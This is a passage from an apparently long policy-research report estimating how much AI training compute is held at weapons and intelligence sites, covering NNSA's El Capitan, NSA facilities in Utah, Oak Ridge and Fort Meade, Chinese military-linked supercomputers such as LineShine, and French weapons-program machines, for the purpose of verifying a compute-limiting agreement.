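NNSA is responsible for the classified part of Genesis. Jamison (2026), in *The Genesis Mission*, describes the agency's role as classified AI development, data management and "advanced model capabilities". NNSA (2026) presents the Mission and Vision supercomputers as the kind of partnership with industry that Genesis calls for. Of the new named machines, Mission and its first stage, Starlight, are intended for classified work, while Lux, Discovery and Vision are for unclassified research.

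One early product is Aires Tide, an experimental flight vehicle that NNSA developed with AI, supercomputing and 3D printing. NNSA (2026) credits this approach with reducing the time and cost of moving from design to flight test. Such a project may not involve training a large model. Congress has also given NNSA $115 million, less than a fifth of El Capitan's cost, to speed up nuclear security work with AI. Still, a weapons agency with an official program of classified AI development could plausibly describe a training run as part of its normal work. An agreement that exempted stockpile stewardship from inspection would have to specify whether the exemption also covered Genesis.

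### What the laboratories publish and what they keep secret

Outsiders can learn a good deal about the hardware. LLNL's public guide gives El Capitan's chip count, memory, network speed and peak power, and readers can check some of these numbers against one another. AMD lists a maximum power of 760 watts for the MI300A, so 46,080 chips would draw 35 MW at most, close to the 36 MW that LLNL lists for the whole machine. To go unnoticed, a false chip count would have to match the power figures, the photographs and the supplier's records.

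Some of the spending is also public. The Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Laboratory Tables* (2026) show that Livermore's simulation and computing budget fell from $297 million in 2025 to $238 million in 2026, with a request for $233 million in 2027. These sums pay for much more than chips, so this budget line, at least, has little room for a second, undisclosed El Capitan.

The laboratories don't fully explain why they are so open, but several reasons are apparent. Congress pays for the machines and expects to know what it is buying. Suppliers want the publicity, and AMD advertises the MI300A's use in El Capitan in the chip's data sheet. Users need manuals, and people working on El Capitan's unclassified sister systems use the same ones. The hardware isn't secret anyway, since HPC7, sixth on the TOP500 list, uses the same HPE platform and AMD chips as El Capitan. Publicity may also support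 deterrence, since rivals who believe that American simulations are good have less reason to doubt that untested warheads would work.

Little is public about El Capitan's workloads. Axios reported that it would handle classified tasks for the nuclear stockpile and "a variety of other unspecified simulations". The weapons codes, their input data and their results are secret, and some of the computer's documentation is available only to people with accounts. LeGendre and Bertsch's summary lists the acceptance benchmarks by name but omits their results. One of the benchmarks was LBANN, which trains neural networks, so the laboratory has at least some idea of how well El Capitan trains them.

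According to Gonsiorowski's presentation, LLNL already provides versions of PyTorch, the standard programming framework for AI, optimized for El Capitan and its siblings, with advice on using many nodes at once. Officials at the dedication expected AI to become a significant part of the work. This doesn't imply frontier-scale training, because researchers can also use PyTorch to train small models that speed up parts of a physics simulation. An outsider would need to know how many chips each job used, and for how long, to distinguish the two.

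LLNL did publish something like this, covering a short period. LeGendre and Bertsch chart how many jobs of each size El Capitan ran from January 1 to March 16, 2025. The chart ends there because the machine then moved to the classified network.

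## What is publicly known of NSA computing in Utah and Oak Ridge

The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects government networks. Unlike the American weapons laboratories, it does not publish which chips it buys. But it has to ask Congress for money to construct buildings, and most of those requests are public. Outsiders therefore know a good deal about the floors, transformers and chillers at some NSA sites, and almost nothing about the computers inside. The Utah Data Center has the best public records of these sites. It has enough power for about 50,000 H100s, but probably holds far fewer.

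The table lists the main claims about these sites, graded by source. "Official document" means a budget request or contract notice, "official statement" means something officials told the public, and "guess" means an outsider's estimate.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The NSA designed the Utah site for 65 MW of technical load | Official document |
| The Utah site has about 1 million square feet of floor space | Official statement |
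| The Utah site supports cybersecurity work | Official statement |
| The Utah site can pump 1.7 million gallons of water a day | Journalism |
| The Utah site can store up to about 12 exabytes | Guess, from leaked blueprints |
| The Utah site can store zettabytes or yottabytes | Guess |
| Fort Meade has a 60 MW high-performance computing center | Journalism |
| The NSA ran a secret supercomputer at Oak Ridge | Journalism, from former officials |
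| Planners proposed a 200 MW computing center at Oak Ridge | Journalism, from an internal presentation |
| An NSA site holds a large AI training cluster | Guess |

### The Utah Data Center

The Utah Data Center is at Camp Williams, a National Guard base south of Salt Lake City. DoDEA's *FY 2011 Military Construction Program* (2010), a volume of Pentagon budget papers covering military schools and NSA projects, gives the fullest official account of it. The NSA planned to spend $1.53 billion on the 200-acre site. Electrical equipment was the largest item at $649 million, more than eleven times the cost of the building shells. The Army Corps of Engineers, which managed construction, awarded a contract for $1.2 billion of the work in September 2010, according to Nextgov's *Army awards $1.2 billion contract for NSA data center in Utah* (2010).

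A press release, NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), gives the floor area as one million square feet, but only about a tenth of that is for computers. Dark Reading's *Army Awards $1.2 Billion NSA Data Center Contract* reported 100,000 square feet of raised floor for the machines and more than 900,000 for technical support and administration. (It also gave the total, including outbuildings, as 1.5 million square meters, which is nearly twice the area of the whole site. The correct unit is presumably square feet.)

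The journalist James Bamford reported in Wired in 2012 that the site could pump 1.7 million gallons of water a day, which is the figure usually cited. Removing 65 MW of heat by evaporation takes roughly 600,000 gallons a day, so the pumps seem to have ample spare capacity.

Some accounts give the site's power as 30 MW and others as 65 MW, because the NSA first planned to build in two stages. Data Center Knowledge's *DPR Team Awarded NSA Utah Contract* (2010) quotes the defense budget for fiscal 2010 as requiring "a 30MW technical load data center and infrastructure for 65MW". The Department of War's official index, *Defense Wide Budget Documentation*, lists the NSA's request for that year. DatacenterDynamics reported that Congress had approved $800 million for the first stage, half the planned total. By February 2010 the NSA was describing a single 65 MW project, and the Army's invitation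 to builders, copied in HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2010), specified 65 MW as well.

The 65 MW is a design figure, and the actual load is secret. The Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute's *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026) lists the site at 54 MW, but the institute compiled its list from commercial directories, permits and news reports. Either figure was large in 2010, but Meta's five data centers at nearby Eagle Mountain now total 200 MW.

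### The storage claims

Much of the early coverage was about how much data the site could store. In 2009 Bamford linked it to yottabytes of data (a yottabyte is 10²⁴ bytes, or a trillion terabytes). His figure came from a report for the Defense Department on how much data military sensors might produce by 2015, so it was never a specification for Utah. William Binney, a former NSA official who left in 2001, years before the agency designed the site, later estimated 5 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a thousandth of a yottabyte). News organizations repeated his figure.

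The 65 MW power supply could not have run enough disks to store either amount. A large hard drive in 2013 held 4 terabytes and drew about 7 watts, so 5 zettabytes would have needed 1.25 billion drives and nearly 9 GW. Drives using all 65 MW would have held about 37 exabytes, less than a hundredth of Binney's estimate. Tapes use no power while sitting on a shelf, but 5 zettabytes would have filled hundreds of millions of cartridges. In 2013 Forbes obtained blueprints of the data halls and showed them to two experts. One estimated a capacity of about 12 exabytes and the other less than 3.

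Even a correct storage figure would be little help in estimating AI training capacity. The text used to train a leading language model takes up something like 100 terabytes, which would fit on a few dozen of those drives, and storing more intercepted phone calls would not make training any faster.

### How many AI chips could Utah hold?

Power sets a more useful limit. Nvidia's standard server for eight H100s draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.3 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the processors, memory and fans. Like technical load, this figure excludes the building's cooling, so the maximum is:

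*65,000 kW ÷ 1.3 kW ≈ 50,000 H100s*

The chips would fit on the raised floor. At four servers per rack, they would need about 1,600 racks, leaving more than 60 square feet for each rack.

A cluster of that size would be about 5 percent of Colossus 2. Under the assumptions of the earlier worked example, it could perform about 1.5×10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, roughly a third of the estimate for Grok 4. It would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about 14 hours. If the site has only 54 MW, the maximum falls to about 42,000 H100s. Newer chips would allow more computing for the same power. Nvidia's rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws about 130 kilowatts and counts as about 180 H100e, so 65 MW could support about 90,000 H100e.

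The real number is probably much lower. The NSA designed the site around 2010, before GPUs became the standard tool for training neural networks, and storage servers and databases presumably use much of the power. Glenn Gaffney, then a deputy director of national intelligence, linked the center to cybersecurity in Deseret News' *Big Brother is coming* (2009). The budget papers call for infrastructure to support "state-of-the-art high-performance computing devices", which Nextgov took to mean a supercomputer. But a supercomputer of that period would have had little AI capacity by today's standards.

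Cost is another reason for doubt. At $25,000 to $30,000 each, 50,000 H100s would cost at least $1.25 billion, about as much as the construction contract. A leaked intelligence budget gave the NSA $10.8 billion for 2013, and the purchase would take more than a tenth of a budget that size. Intelligence agencies have also reportedly been short of AI chips. All of this evidence is indirect, and the public record is as consistent with a few thousand AI accelerators at Utah as with none.

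### What a refit would take

Fans can cool an ordinary rack of storage servers, which draws perhaps 5 to 15 kilowatts. A rack of 32 H100s draws about 40 kilowatts, near the practical limit for air cooling, and the 72-chip Blackwell rack needs liquid cooling. Technicians would have to run coolant through metal plates on the chips and install heat exchangers to pass the heat to the building's chilled water. They would also have to install heavier power feeds to the racks and a fast network connecting all the chips. Meanwhile, the NSA would have to move the existing work elsewhere or empty one hall at a time.

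The Utah site would be easier to convert to AI training than most storage sites. According to DoDEA's volume, the NSA asked for chilled water that could serve both air-cooled and water-cooled machines, with pipes sized for the full electrical heat load. It also asked for floors that could bear 1,500 pounds per square foot. A Blackwell rack weighs about 3,000 pounds, and its load per square foot is less than a third of that limit.

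Such a refit might not appear in the construction budget, because the building would stay the same. The public record since 2014 does show one large planned addition. The Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, plans to spend $471 million between fiscal 2027 and 2029 on a "Consolidation - Mission Facility" at Camp Williams. It seems to be mostly offices. An Army Corps of Engineers notice, copied by FedOps, describes administrative space, conference rooms, storage, and some equipment and communications space. Another copy, G2Xchange's *USACE SPK Design Build (DB) Construction, NSA-U Consolidation Mission Facility, Utah*, adds a commons building and a parking structure. The bidding deadline was August 17, 2026, according to OpenGrants' *USACE SPK DB Construction*, so the building is years from completion. The Gardner Institute's list of Utah data centers under construction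 or permitted includes no NSA project.

The published NSA projects for fiscal 2027 add up to exactly the $317 million in the Department of War's *Agency Summary*, so that total does not include an unlisted data hall. But the classified intelligence budget presumably covers the computers themselves, and the NSA has sometimes requested construction money without saying where it would build. The Department of Defense's *Overseas Contingency Operations Request* (2010) includes $41.9 million for a "Classified Project" at a classified location. That is less than 3 percent of Utah's planned cost but enough for a small data center.

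### Oak Ridge

Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee is best known for open scientific machines such as Frontier. The claim that it also had a secret NSA supercomputer comes mainly from Bamford's 2012 article. According to Bamford, the government started two supercomputing efforts at Oak Ridge in 2004. The open one produced Jaguar, which led the TOP500 list in late 2009. The classified one occupied the Multiprogram Research Facility (Building 5300), which opened in 2006, cost $41 million and covered 214,000 square feet. Bamford wrote that 318 people worked there, using fast computers to break codes, and that the NSA had built a machine faster than Jaguar. He relied heavily on former intelligence officials, most of them unnamed.

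Parts of this account are public. The building exists, and the laboratory has described its work in general terms as national security research. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a public program with NSA support to develop faster supercomputers, and in 2006 it awarded about $250 million to Cray and $244 million to IBM. But those contracts paid for technology that the companies could sell to anyone, so they don't establish that the NSA had a machine at Oak Ridge.

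Bamford also described a 2009 presentation to Energy Department employees about a second building, the Multiprogram Computational Data Center. It would have 260,000 square feet and eventually use about 200 megawatts. At 1.4 kilowatts per H100 including cooling, 200 megawatts would power about 140,000 chips, nearly three times the maximum for Utah.

There are good reasons to doubt that anyone built a center on that scale. The planners wanted an exascale computer (at least one exaFLOP/s), which engineers at the time expected to need an enormous amount of power, but Frontier passed that speed in 2022 using about 21 MW. The NSA's published construction lists for fiscal 2011 and for 2027 to 2031 include no projects in Tennessee, although the Energy Department could own a building that the NSA uses.

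A smaller secret machine is harder to rule out. The laboratory buys its electricity from the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, and its open computers already draw tens of megawatts. Another 5 or 10 MW would be hard to detect in the laboratory's total use. Any machine from the time of Bamford's reporting would now be obsolete, and it is not publicly known whether the NSA replaced it, or with what.

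### Fort Meade and other sites

The NSA's headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland, may matter more for computing than Utah does. Power was a problem there in the 2000s. Pickens's *NSA To Build 20-Acre Data Center In Utah* cites a Baltimore Sun report that the agency had used all the electricity the local grid could supply and could not switch on several new supercomputers. The account is secondhand, but it fits Gaffney's statement that cheap, abundant power was one reason for choosing Utah. It also fits the NSA's fiscal 2011 request for $219 million for a new substation and a 55 MW backup power plant at headquarters.

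In 2013 the NSA broke ground on a High Performance Computing Center at Fort Meade. The trade press reported a cost of about $860 million, a design power of 60 MW, and support for both air-cooled and liquid-cooled machines. At 1.3 kilowatts per chip, that would be enough power for about 46,000 H100s, almost as many as the Utah site could run. Judging by its name, the center holds supercomputers, but the NSA hasn't disclosed which chips they use. The agency's largest current project at Fort Meade, Building 5 on the East Campus, is for offices and operations, according to NSA's *FY 2026 Military Construction, Defense-Wide* (2025).

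The same request includes $500 million to buy a campus in San Antonio, Texas, that the NSA already leases and wants to keep out of foreign ownership. The campus has about 953,000 square feet of buildings, including a data center whose size and power the request doesn't give. The NSA also has regional operations centers in Georgia and Hawaii. Its *Military Construction, Defense-Wide FY 2008 Budget Estimates* requested a combined $236 million for them.

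More is public about the power supply at Menwith Hill, a British base where the NSA operates. In 2010 the station was expanding its backup power to eleven generators of 1.7 MW each, or 18.7 MW in total. The generators had to support all the station's operational equipment during a blackout, so its computers must have used less than that.

### Codebreaking hardware and AI chips

Some of the chips in the NSA's computing halls may be of no use for AI, because codebreaking often calls for different hardware.

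The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key. Each attempt is a short series of operations on bits, such as shifting, swapping and comparing them. The attempts are independent, so the chips hardly need to communicate. Custom chips do this best, and the NSA's Cold War machines often used specialized circuits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine with about 1,800 custom chips that found a 56-bit key in under three days. Such chips can't do the matrix arithmetic that AI training needs, so a hall full of them would count as zero H100e.

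Trying every key is hopeless against modern ciphers with 128-bit keys, so attackers look for weaknesses such as easily guessed passwords. GPUs are good at guessing passwords, but they do this with their ordinary integer circuits. In an H100, these are roughly a thirtieth as fast as the matrix circuits are in 16-bit arithmetic. An agency that bought GPUs only to guess passwords would have little reason to pay for matrix circuits, but any GPUs it bought that had them could also train models.

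Public-key encryption helps secure most internet connections, and attacking it can involve factoring a very large number. The best-known method first searches for relations between smaller numbers, and thousands of separate processors can share that search. It then combines the results into a huge system of equations in which every value is 0 or 1. Solving the system takes a lot of memory and a fast network, as AI training does, but the arithmetic is different. In 2020, researchers factored a 250-digit number on general-purpose processors, using the equivalent of 2,700 years on a single processor core.

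Signals analysis has much more in common with AI. GPUs are well suited to separating a radio signal into its frequencies. Transcribing calls, translating messages and recognizing faces all use neural networks, so an agency that processes large numbers of intercepts has good reason to buy AI accelerators. For this kind of inference, each small group of chips can hold its own copy of a model and work independently. Ten thousand accelerators bought for transcription might therefore need a faster network before they could train one large model together. Adding that network would be much easier than obtaining the chips, and an inspector who saw only the chip purchases would not know whether the agency had added one.

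## Chinese military-linked supercomputers

Scientific papers describe China's large state supercomputers down to the individual chip, whereas outsiders know more about the NSA's buildings than its computers. But the papers rarely reveal how much of a machine's time goes to the armed forces. A military university and an army-owned institute developed the best-known machines, yet many of these computers are in civilian centers that university researchers also use.

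### The builders and the export restrictions

The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha answers to the Central Military Commission, which commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA). NUDT built Yinhe-1, China's first supercomputer, in 1983, and later the Tianhe line. Tianhe-1A ranked first on the TOP500 list in November 2010, and Tianhe-2 ranked first from 2013 to 2015.

The rival Sunway line comes from a group of institutes around the Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology in Wuxi. According to the US Commerce Department, the 56th Research Institute of the PLA's General Staff owns the Jiangnan Institute. Outside analysts placed the 56th in the General Staff's signals-intelligence department, China's nearest counterpart to the NSA, before the PLA reorganized in the mid-2010s. Sunway TaihuLight, which uses Chinese processors, led the TOP500 from 2016 until an American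 machine overtook it in 2018.

The Commerce Department has put most of these organizations on its Entity List. American companies need a license to sell controlled goods to anyone on the list, and the department usually refuses to grant one.

| Date | Organizations added | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|
| February 2015 | NUDT; the national supercomputing centers in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin | Belief that Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2 did nuclear-weapons work |
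| June 2019 | The Jiangnan Institute; the computer maker Sugon; three related chip companies | The institute's mission of military modernization; Sugon's acknowledged military customers |
| April 2021 | Three chip designers, including Phytium; the centers in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou | Building supercomputers for military users, military modernization or weapons of mass destruction programs |

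The department's stated reasons for the listings became vaguer over time. In 2015 it named two machines and one suspected use. In 2021 it gave a single explanation for seven organizations and joined the possible reasons with "and/or", so it is unclear which apply to the Shenzhen center. The listings record what American officials believed, but they don't establish that any particular computer ran a weapons code.

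In October 2022 the United States extended its supply restrictions beyond named organizations to any Chinese supercomputer that exceeds 100 petaFLOP/s (0.1 exaFLOP/s) in double precision and fits within a set volume.

### The exascale machines that China did not submit

China had 228 systems on the TOP500 list in November 2019. By November 2026 it had 18, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026). Reuters' *China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer* (2026) reports that China stopped submitting systems in 2023, after years of export controls. China's largest machines were absent from the list before 2023. Two exascale computers, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3, were reportedly running by 2021, and either would have beaten Japan's Fugaku, which then led the list with 442 petaFLOP/s.

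Export controls are a plausible reason that China stopped submitting its leading supercomputers to the TOP500 ranking, because publicity had hurt Chinese supercomputing before. The two machines the Commerce Department named in 2015 had both topped the ranking. NUDT then lost access to the Intel chips it wanted for upgrading Tianhe-2 and had to develop its own accelerator. A TOP500 entry also identifies a machine's processor and network, which helps American officials work out which suppliers to restrict next.

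The scientists who used the unlisted machines still wanted credit for their work, so they published their results. In 2021 a Chinese team won the Gordon Bell Prize, the leading award for supercomputer applications, by simulating a quantum circuit on about 42 million cores of the new Sunway machine, and reported 4.4 exaFLOP/s in mixed precision. Researchers on a project called BaGuaLu then used the same machine to train neural networks with trillions of parameters at more than one exaFLOP/s. So by early 2022 a computer from an army-linked institute was doing very large AI training runs without having appeared in the TOP500.

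Later papers give enough detail for an estimate. *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* (2025) describes the new Sunway as having 102,400 nodes, each with one processor that reaches 55.3 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The total is about 5.7 exaFLOP/s, which matches the theoretical peak of about 5,700 H100s at the same precision, a small AI cluster by 2026 standards.

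Less is public about Tianhe-3, at the national center in Tianjin. In 2022, NUDT researchers described an accelerator called MT-3000, which outsiders believe Tianhe-3 uses. In May 2026 the center announced a platform that joins Tianhe-3 to a Chinese-made AI system, according to GMT8 Press' *Tianjin releases Ultra-Intelligence Number Three Hundred Billion Trillion-Level Fusion Device Platform* (2026). The title is a machine translation of a phrase that seems to mean "three times exascale", for one exascale supercomputer, one exascale AI system and an exabyte of storage. An exaFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic takes only about 1,000 H100s.

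### What was public about LineShine, and when

LineShine, the current leader of the TOP500, tests how long a state can keep a very large computer out of view. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) called it "previously unlisted" when it entered in first place in June 2026 with 2.198 exaFLOP/s. TechSpot's stronger claim that it was "previously unannounced" is wrong.

The center's plan for an exascale machine was public by about 2018. Unlock Blockchain, relaying a report in a state newspaper, quoted one of the center's managers on a likely budget of 3 billion yuan (about $470 million). The city approved the building in June 2023. Its planning permit, Shenzhen Municipal Government's *建设工程规划许可证* (2023), describes an "upgrade" of the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen with 116,815 square meters of floor space. Dongarra (2026), in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System*, dates the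 start of hardware development to the same year. (Jack Dongarra helps to compile the TOP500.)

The LX2 processor appeared in print in August 2025, when the flame-simulation paper reported tests on an "LS pilot system" of 256 nodes with two LX2 chips each. The paper lists "over 256" cores per node, which is accurate but vague, since each node in the finished machine has 608.

The full machine became public in April 2026, when the center's director told a conference in Shenzhen that its 47,000 processors in 92 cabinets would reach two exaFLOP/s, according to TechRadar. *Extreme-Scale Atomistic Simulation of Real-Temperature Magnetic Skyrmion Dynamics by Coupled Spin-Lattice Modeling* (2026) also dates the unveiling to April.

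A careful reader of Chinese sources could therefore have known about the project eight years before the machine entered the ranking, the building three years before, the chip ten months before and the machine's approximate size two months before. City officials, builders, suppliers and several research teams knew more, and foreign intelligence agencies probably did too.

But this was an easy test, because nobody seems to have tried very hard to hide LineShine. A government that wanted to conceal a cluster would stop its scientists from publishing and wouldn't put the chips in a building called a national supercomputing center. The permit also contained nothing about the hardware, so an inspector who found it in 2023 would have known that a large computer was coming, but not whether it would contain AI accelerators.

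The system's full size is still unclear. The benchmark run used 22,680 nodes, while Lockwood infers from a network diagram that the full system has 23,552. The difference is only 4 percent, but he also notes that the system could grow to 100,000 nodes. The center also has not disclosed who designed or manufactured the LX2. One industry analyst calls it a Huawei chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *China bypasses US GPU bans with 1.54-exaflops 'LineShine' supercomputer*, and Lockwood lists Huawei's mathematical and communication libraries among its software. That evidence is circumstantial, because programmers can use one company's libraries on another company's chip. The manufacturer would matter to a Verifier because the factory's output limits how many more LX2s China could have elsewhere.

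Observers can also only guess why China submitted the machine. Addison Snell, who runs a research firm that follows the industry, told Reuters that the machine's rank surprised him less than its owners' wish for recognition. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California suggested that China wants to persuade the world that export controls don't work. LineShine may not be an isolated case. China Telecom entered a cloud system with Chinese processors and accelerators in November 2026, according to ServerNews' *Самый скучный TOP500 за всю историю, но с небольшим китайским сюрпризом* (2026).

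### How much AI training LineShine can do

LineShine has no separate accelerators, but it can train neural networks because every core of its LX2 processors contains a small matrix unit. Each LX2 has a peak of 241 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Together, the 45,360 processors in the benchmark run would reach 10.9 exaFLOP/s, equal to the theoretical peak of 11,000 H100s. The 8-bit peak would be twice as high, but it is for integer arithmetic, which is more useful for inference than for training.

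Its results fall well short of the paper rating. On the mixed-precision HPL-MxP test, LineShine reached less than half of El Capitan's 16.7 exaFLOP/s.

The most direct evidence comes from a training run. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Transforming the Use of Earth Observation Data*, trained a model with 6.3 billion parameters that compresses satellite images and reconstructs them. They used 40,960 of LineShine's processors and sustained 1.54 exaFLOP/s in a 16-bit format, a utilization of 15.7 percent. If H100s ran at the 40 percent utilization assumed in the earlier worked example, the number needed to match this would be:

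*1.54×10¹⁸ ÷ (9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 3,900 H100s*

This estimate depends heavily on the 40 percent utilization figure. Zhang and colleagues list a language-model run on 6,144 H100s that reached only 23 percent, and at that rate matching LineShine would take about 6,700 H100s. A fair conversion is therefore 4,000 to 7,000 H100s, or one-third to two-thirds of the machine's rating on paper.

If LineShine kept up this speed for 90 days, it would perform about 1.2×10²⁵ FLOP, slightly more than the European Union's threshold for systemic risk and about three-fifths of GPT-4's estimated training compute. It would pass the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in about eight days.

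LineShine ran one training job at 1.54 exaFLOP/s, which some headlines mistook for the speed of the whole machine. The job used 16-bit arithmetic but ran more slowly than the 64-bit HPL benchmark does on LineShine, even though the machine's peak speed is four times as high in 16-bit as in 64-bit.

Zhang and colleagues give several reasons for the low utilization. Each processor has eight groups of cores, and each group has only 4 gigabytes of fast memory. A core can read from its own group's fast memory at 450 gigabytes per second, but at only 45 from memory attached to the other processor in the node. Standard AI software is also designed for GPUs, and it spends a lot of time on scheduling and communication when it runs on ordinary processors. Better software could raise utilization, but programmers can only work around the small memories, which are part of the hardware.

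Training this way also takes a lot of electricity. LineShine draws 42 MW on the HPL test, while 3,900 H100 chips would need about 5 MW before cooling. A government might choose LineShine's design for secret AI training if it couldn't get accelerators, but would be unlikely to choose it otherwise.

### LineShine's connections to the armed forces

LineShine's owners are civilian. Shenzhen's science and technology commission applied for the 2023 planning permit. Shenzhen Municipal Government's *深圳市2026年重大项目清单* (2026), a list of the city's major projects, names the commission's successor and a local development company as the owners of the upgrade.

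Its chief designer, Lu Yutong, spent much of her career at NUDT, the PLA's university. She took her bachelor's, master's and doctoral degrees there and was deputy chief designer of the Tianhe project, according to her biography for SC18, a supercomputing conference. Li (2019), in *Supercomputing star*, says she was also deputy chief designer of the earlier Yinhe machines. SupercomputingAsia's *Prof. Lu Yutong* describes her as director of NUDT's System Software Laboratory, and ISC High Performance's *Contributor Index*, from about 2019, lists her as a professor at both NUDT and Sun Yat-sen University, a civilian institution in Guangzhou. Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking* (2026) lists her as a professor at that university and director of the national centers in Shenzhen and Guangzhou, but doesn't mention a current position at NUDT.

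Both centers are on the Entity List. But the Shenzhen center was listed in 2021, two years before LineShine's hardware development began, so the listing can't be evidence of what the new machine does.

LineShine's published uses are scientific, including climate forecasting, drug discovery and a simulation of the human brain. For the 2026 Gordon Bell awards, researchers submitted 14 projects that used LineShine. Some of the work, such as simulating the airflow around a whole aircraft, would interest air forces, but civilian manufacturers need it too.

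This evidence shows that people trained in the PLA's supercomputing program now run civilian centers, but not that LineShine is a military machine. A machine at one of these centers could do military work without changing owners, and outsiders would see little sign of this in its public projects.

### State clusters with AI accelerators

Other Chinese state machines have far more AI capacity than LineShine. Sugon announced a cluster of 60,000 AI accelerators in Zhengzhou in April 2026, according to China Daily's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026). The cluster belongs to a national network that gives universities, institutes and small companies access to more than 200,000 GPUs. The article doesn't give the speed of Sugon's chips, so it's hard to estimate from the chip count how many H100s they could replace.

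A scientific paper from the same month offers a rough guide. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model of how atoms interact on LineShine and on a second exascale computer, whose location it doesn't give. The second machine has 5,632 nodes with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator is rated at 470 teraFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic. Its total rated speed equals that of about 21,000 H100s, nearly twice LineShine's. If the Zhengzhou cluster's chips are equally fast, it would equal about 28,000 H100s.

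The second machine might be part of the Zhengzhou cluster, so adding the two figures could count the same hardware twice. The dates and the number of chips fit, but Zhou and colleagues don't make the connection.

The United States added Sugon to its Entity List in 2019 partly because of its military customers, but a Sugon cluster that serves thousands of civilian users is not a secure government site. It is still a concern for an agreement, because a military institute could presumably rent time on it like anyone else. To check whether one had, an inspector would need records of which users ran which jobs.

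### What military tenders show

The PLA advertises many of its purchases, and these notices are the most direct evidence about its AI hardware. Most describe small orders. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found 97 AI chips, nearly all American designs, in public PLA purchasing records from eight months of 2020. In tenders that journalists reviewed in January 2024, an unnamed PLA unit in Wuxi sought three Nvidia A100s and one H100, which US rules barred from sale to China. A few chips like these can run a modest model or support a research project, but they can't train a large model from scratch.

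Military suppliers have started to use Chinese chips as well. In 2025, Landship Information Technology, a company that puts AI into military vehicles, advertised a system, built on Huawei chips, that picks out targets in satellite images.

Journalists also found about a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose AI models anyone can download, and one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen. An American official had earlier claimed that procurement records contained more than 150 references to DeepSeek. That count included defense companies as well as the PLA, which may explain much of the difference.

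A PLA tender for DeepSeek is usually a request for inference. The PLA can copy the model onto a closed network without the company's help, and one or two servers with eight high-end chips each can run the largest version. Some military researchers also adapt existing models. In 2024, a group that included members of the PLA's Academy of Military Science described a chatbot they had built from Meta's Llama using about 100,000 records of military dialogue. Adapting a model this way takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for pretraining.

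But public tenders are a poor guide to the total. Military buyers often remove their names and the purpose of the order, and they presumably don't advertise their most sensitive purchases at all. A contractor or university could also buy a large cluster on the PLA's behalf. The tenders show that parts of the PLA want accelerators and ready-made models, but they don't rule out a large secret order.

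### Estimates of military-related computing

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's total demand at about 2.8 million H100e, with a range of 1.9 to 5.6 million, by adding up what different users need. It attributes 45,000 H100e to a category that combines government surveillance, military-adjacent applications and industrial systems. The article gives this figure its lowest confidence because military AI "leaves essentially no public trace".

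The 45,000 figure does not measure the PLA's stock of chips. Surveillance could account for most of it, since China has 600 to 700 million cameras. The figure also assumes that chips serve models continuously. ChinaTalk assumes that installed inference chips are busy 40 to 70 percent of the time, so the installed number for this category would be about 64,000 to 113,000 H100e. The figure excludes training, which the article estimates separately. That estimate includes five "state and military-adjacent actors" but does not give their share.

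Purely military capacity could be from a few hundred H100e, if the small public orders are typical, to around 100,000, if the armed forces account for nearly all of that category. The true figure could be higher still, because the upper estimate leaves out training and ChinaTalk's starting number is a guess. This range is so wide that it barely helps a Verifier decide whether China has declared everything.

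A useful cluster could also be small. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model in 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. That is about 1,300 chips running for 90 days. ChinaTalk suspects that Chinese laboratories understate such figures and multiplies this one by 1.5, which would raise the total to about 1,900 chips, still less than 0.1% of China's estimated stock.

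## Weapons-program supercomputers in France, Britain, Russia and India

France, Britain, Russia and India also simulate nuclear weapons on supercomputers, but their documented machines have little AI capacity. These machines total roughly 2,000 to 3,400 H100e, nearly all of it in France, compared with at least 18,000 for El Capitan. The total excludes Asgard, a classified supercomputer that the French defense ministry bought specifically for AI, because its size isn't public.

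| Country | Machine | Chips | Power | H100e | Date of figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | EXA1, first partition | 12,960 AMD processors | 6 MW | About 70 | 2021 |
| France | EXA1-HE | Nvidia GH200 | About 2–3 MW (estimate) | 1,900–3,300 | 2024 or later |
| France | Asgard | AI accelerators, number not public | — | — | In use June 2026 |
| Britain | Vulcan | AMD processors | — | About 15 | 2019 |
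| Russia | Sarov petaFLOP/s machine | — | — | About 2 | 2011 |
| India | Anupam-Atulya | — | — | Under 40 | Late 2010s |

### France's weapons simulations

The military applications division of France's atomic energy commission (CEA) designs the country's warheads. France held its last nuclear test in 1996, and CEA set up a computing project called Tera so that it could design and guarantee weapons without testing. HP supplied the first machine in 2001, and it ran at 5 teraFLOP/s. The French company Bull supplied one twelve times as fast in 2005. Tera-100, Tera-1000 and the current system, EXA1, followed.

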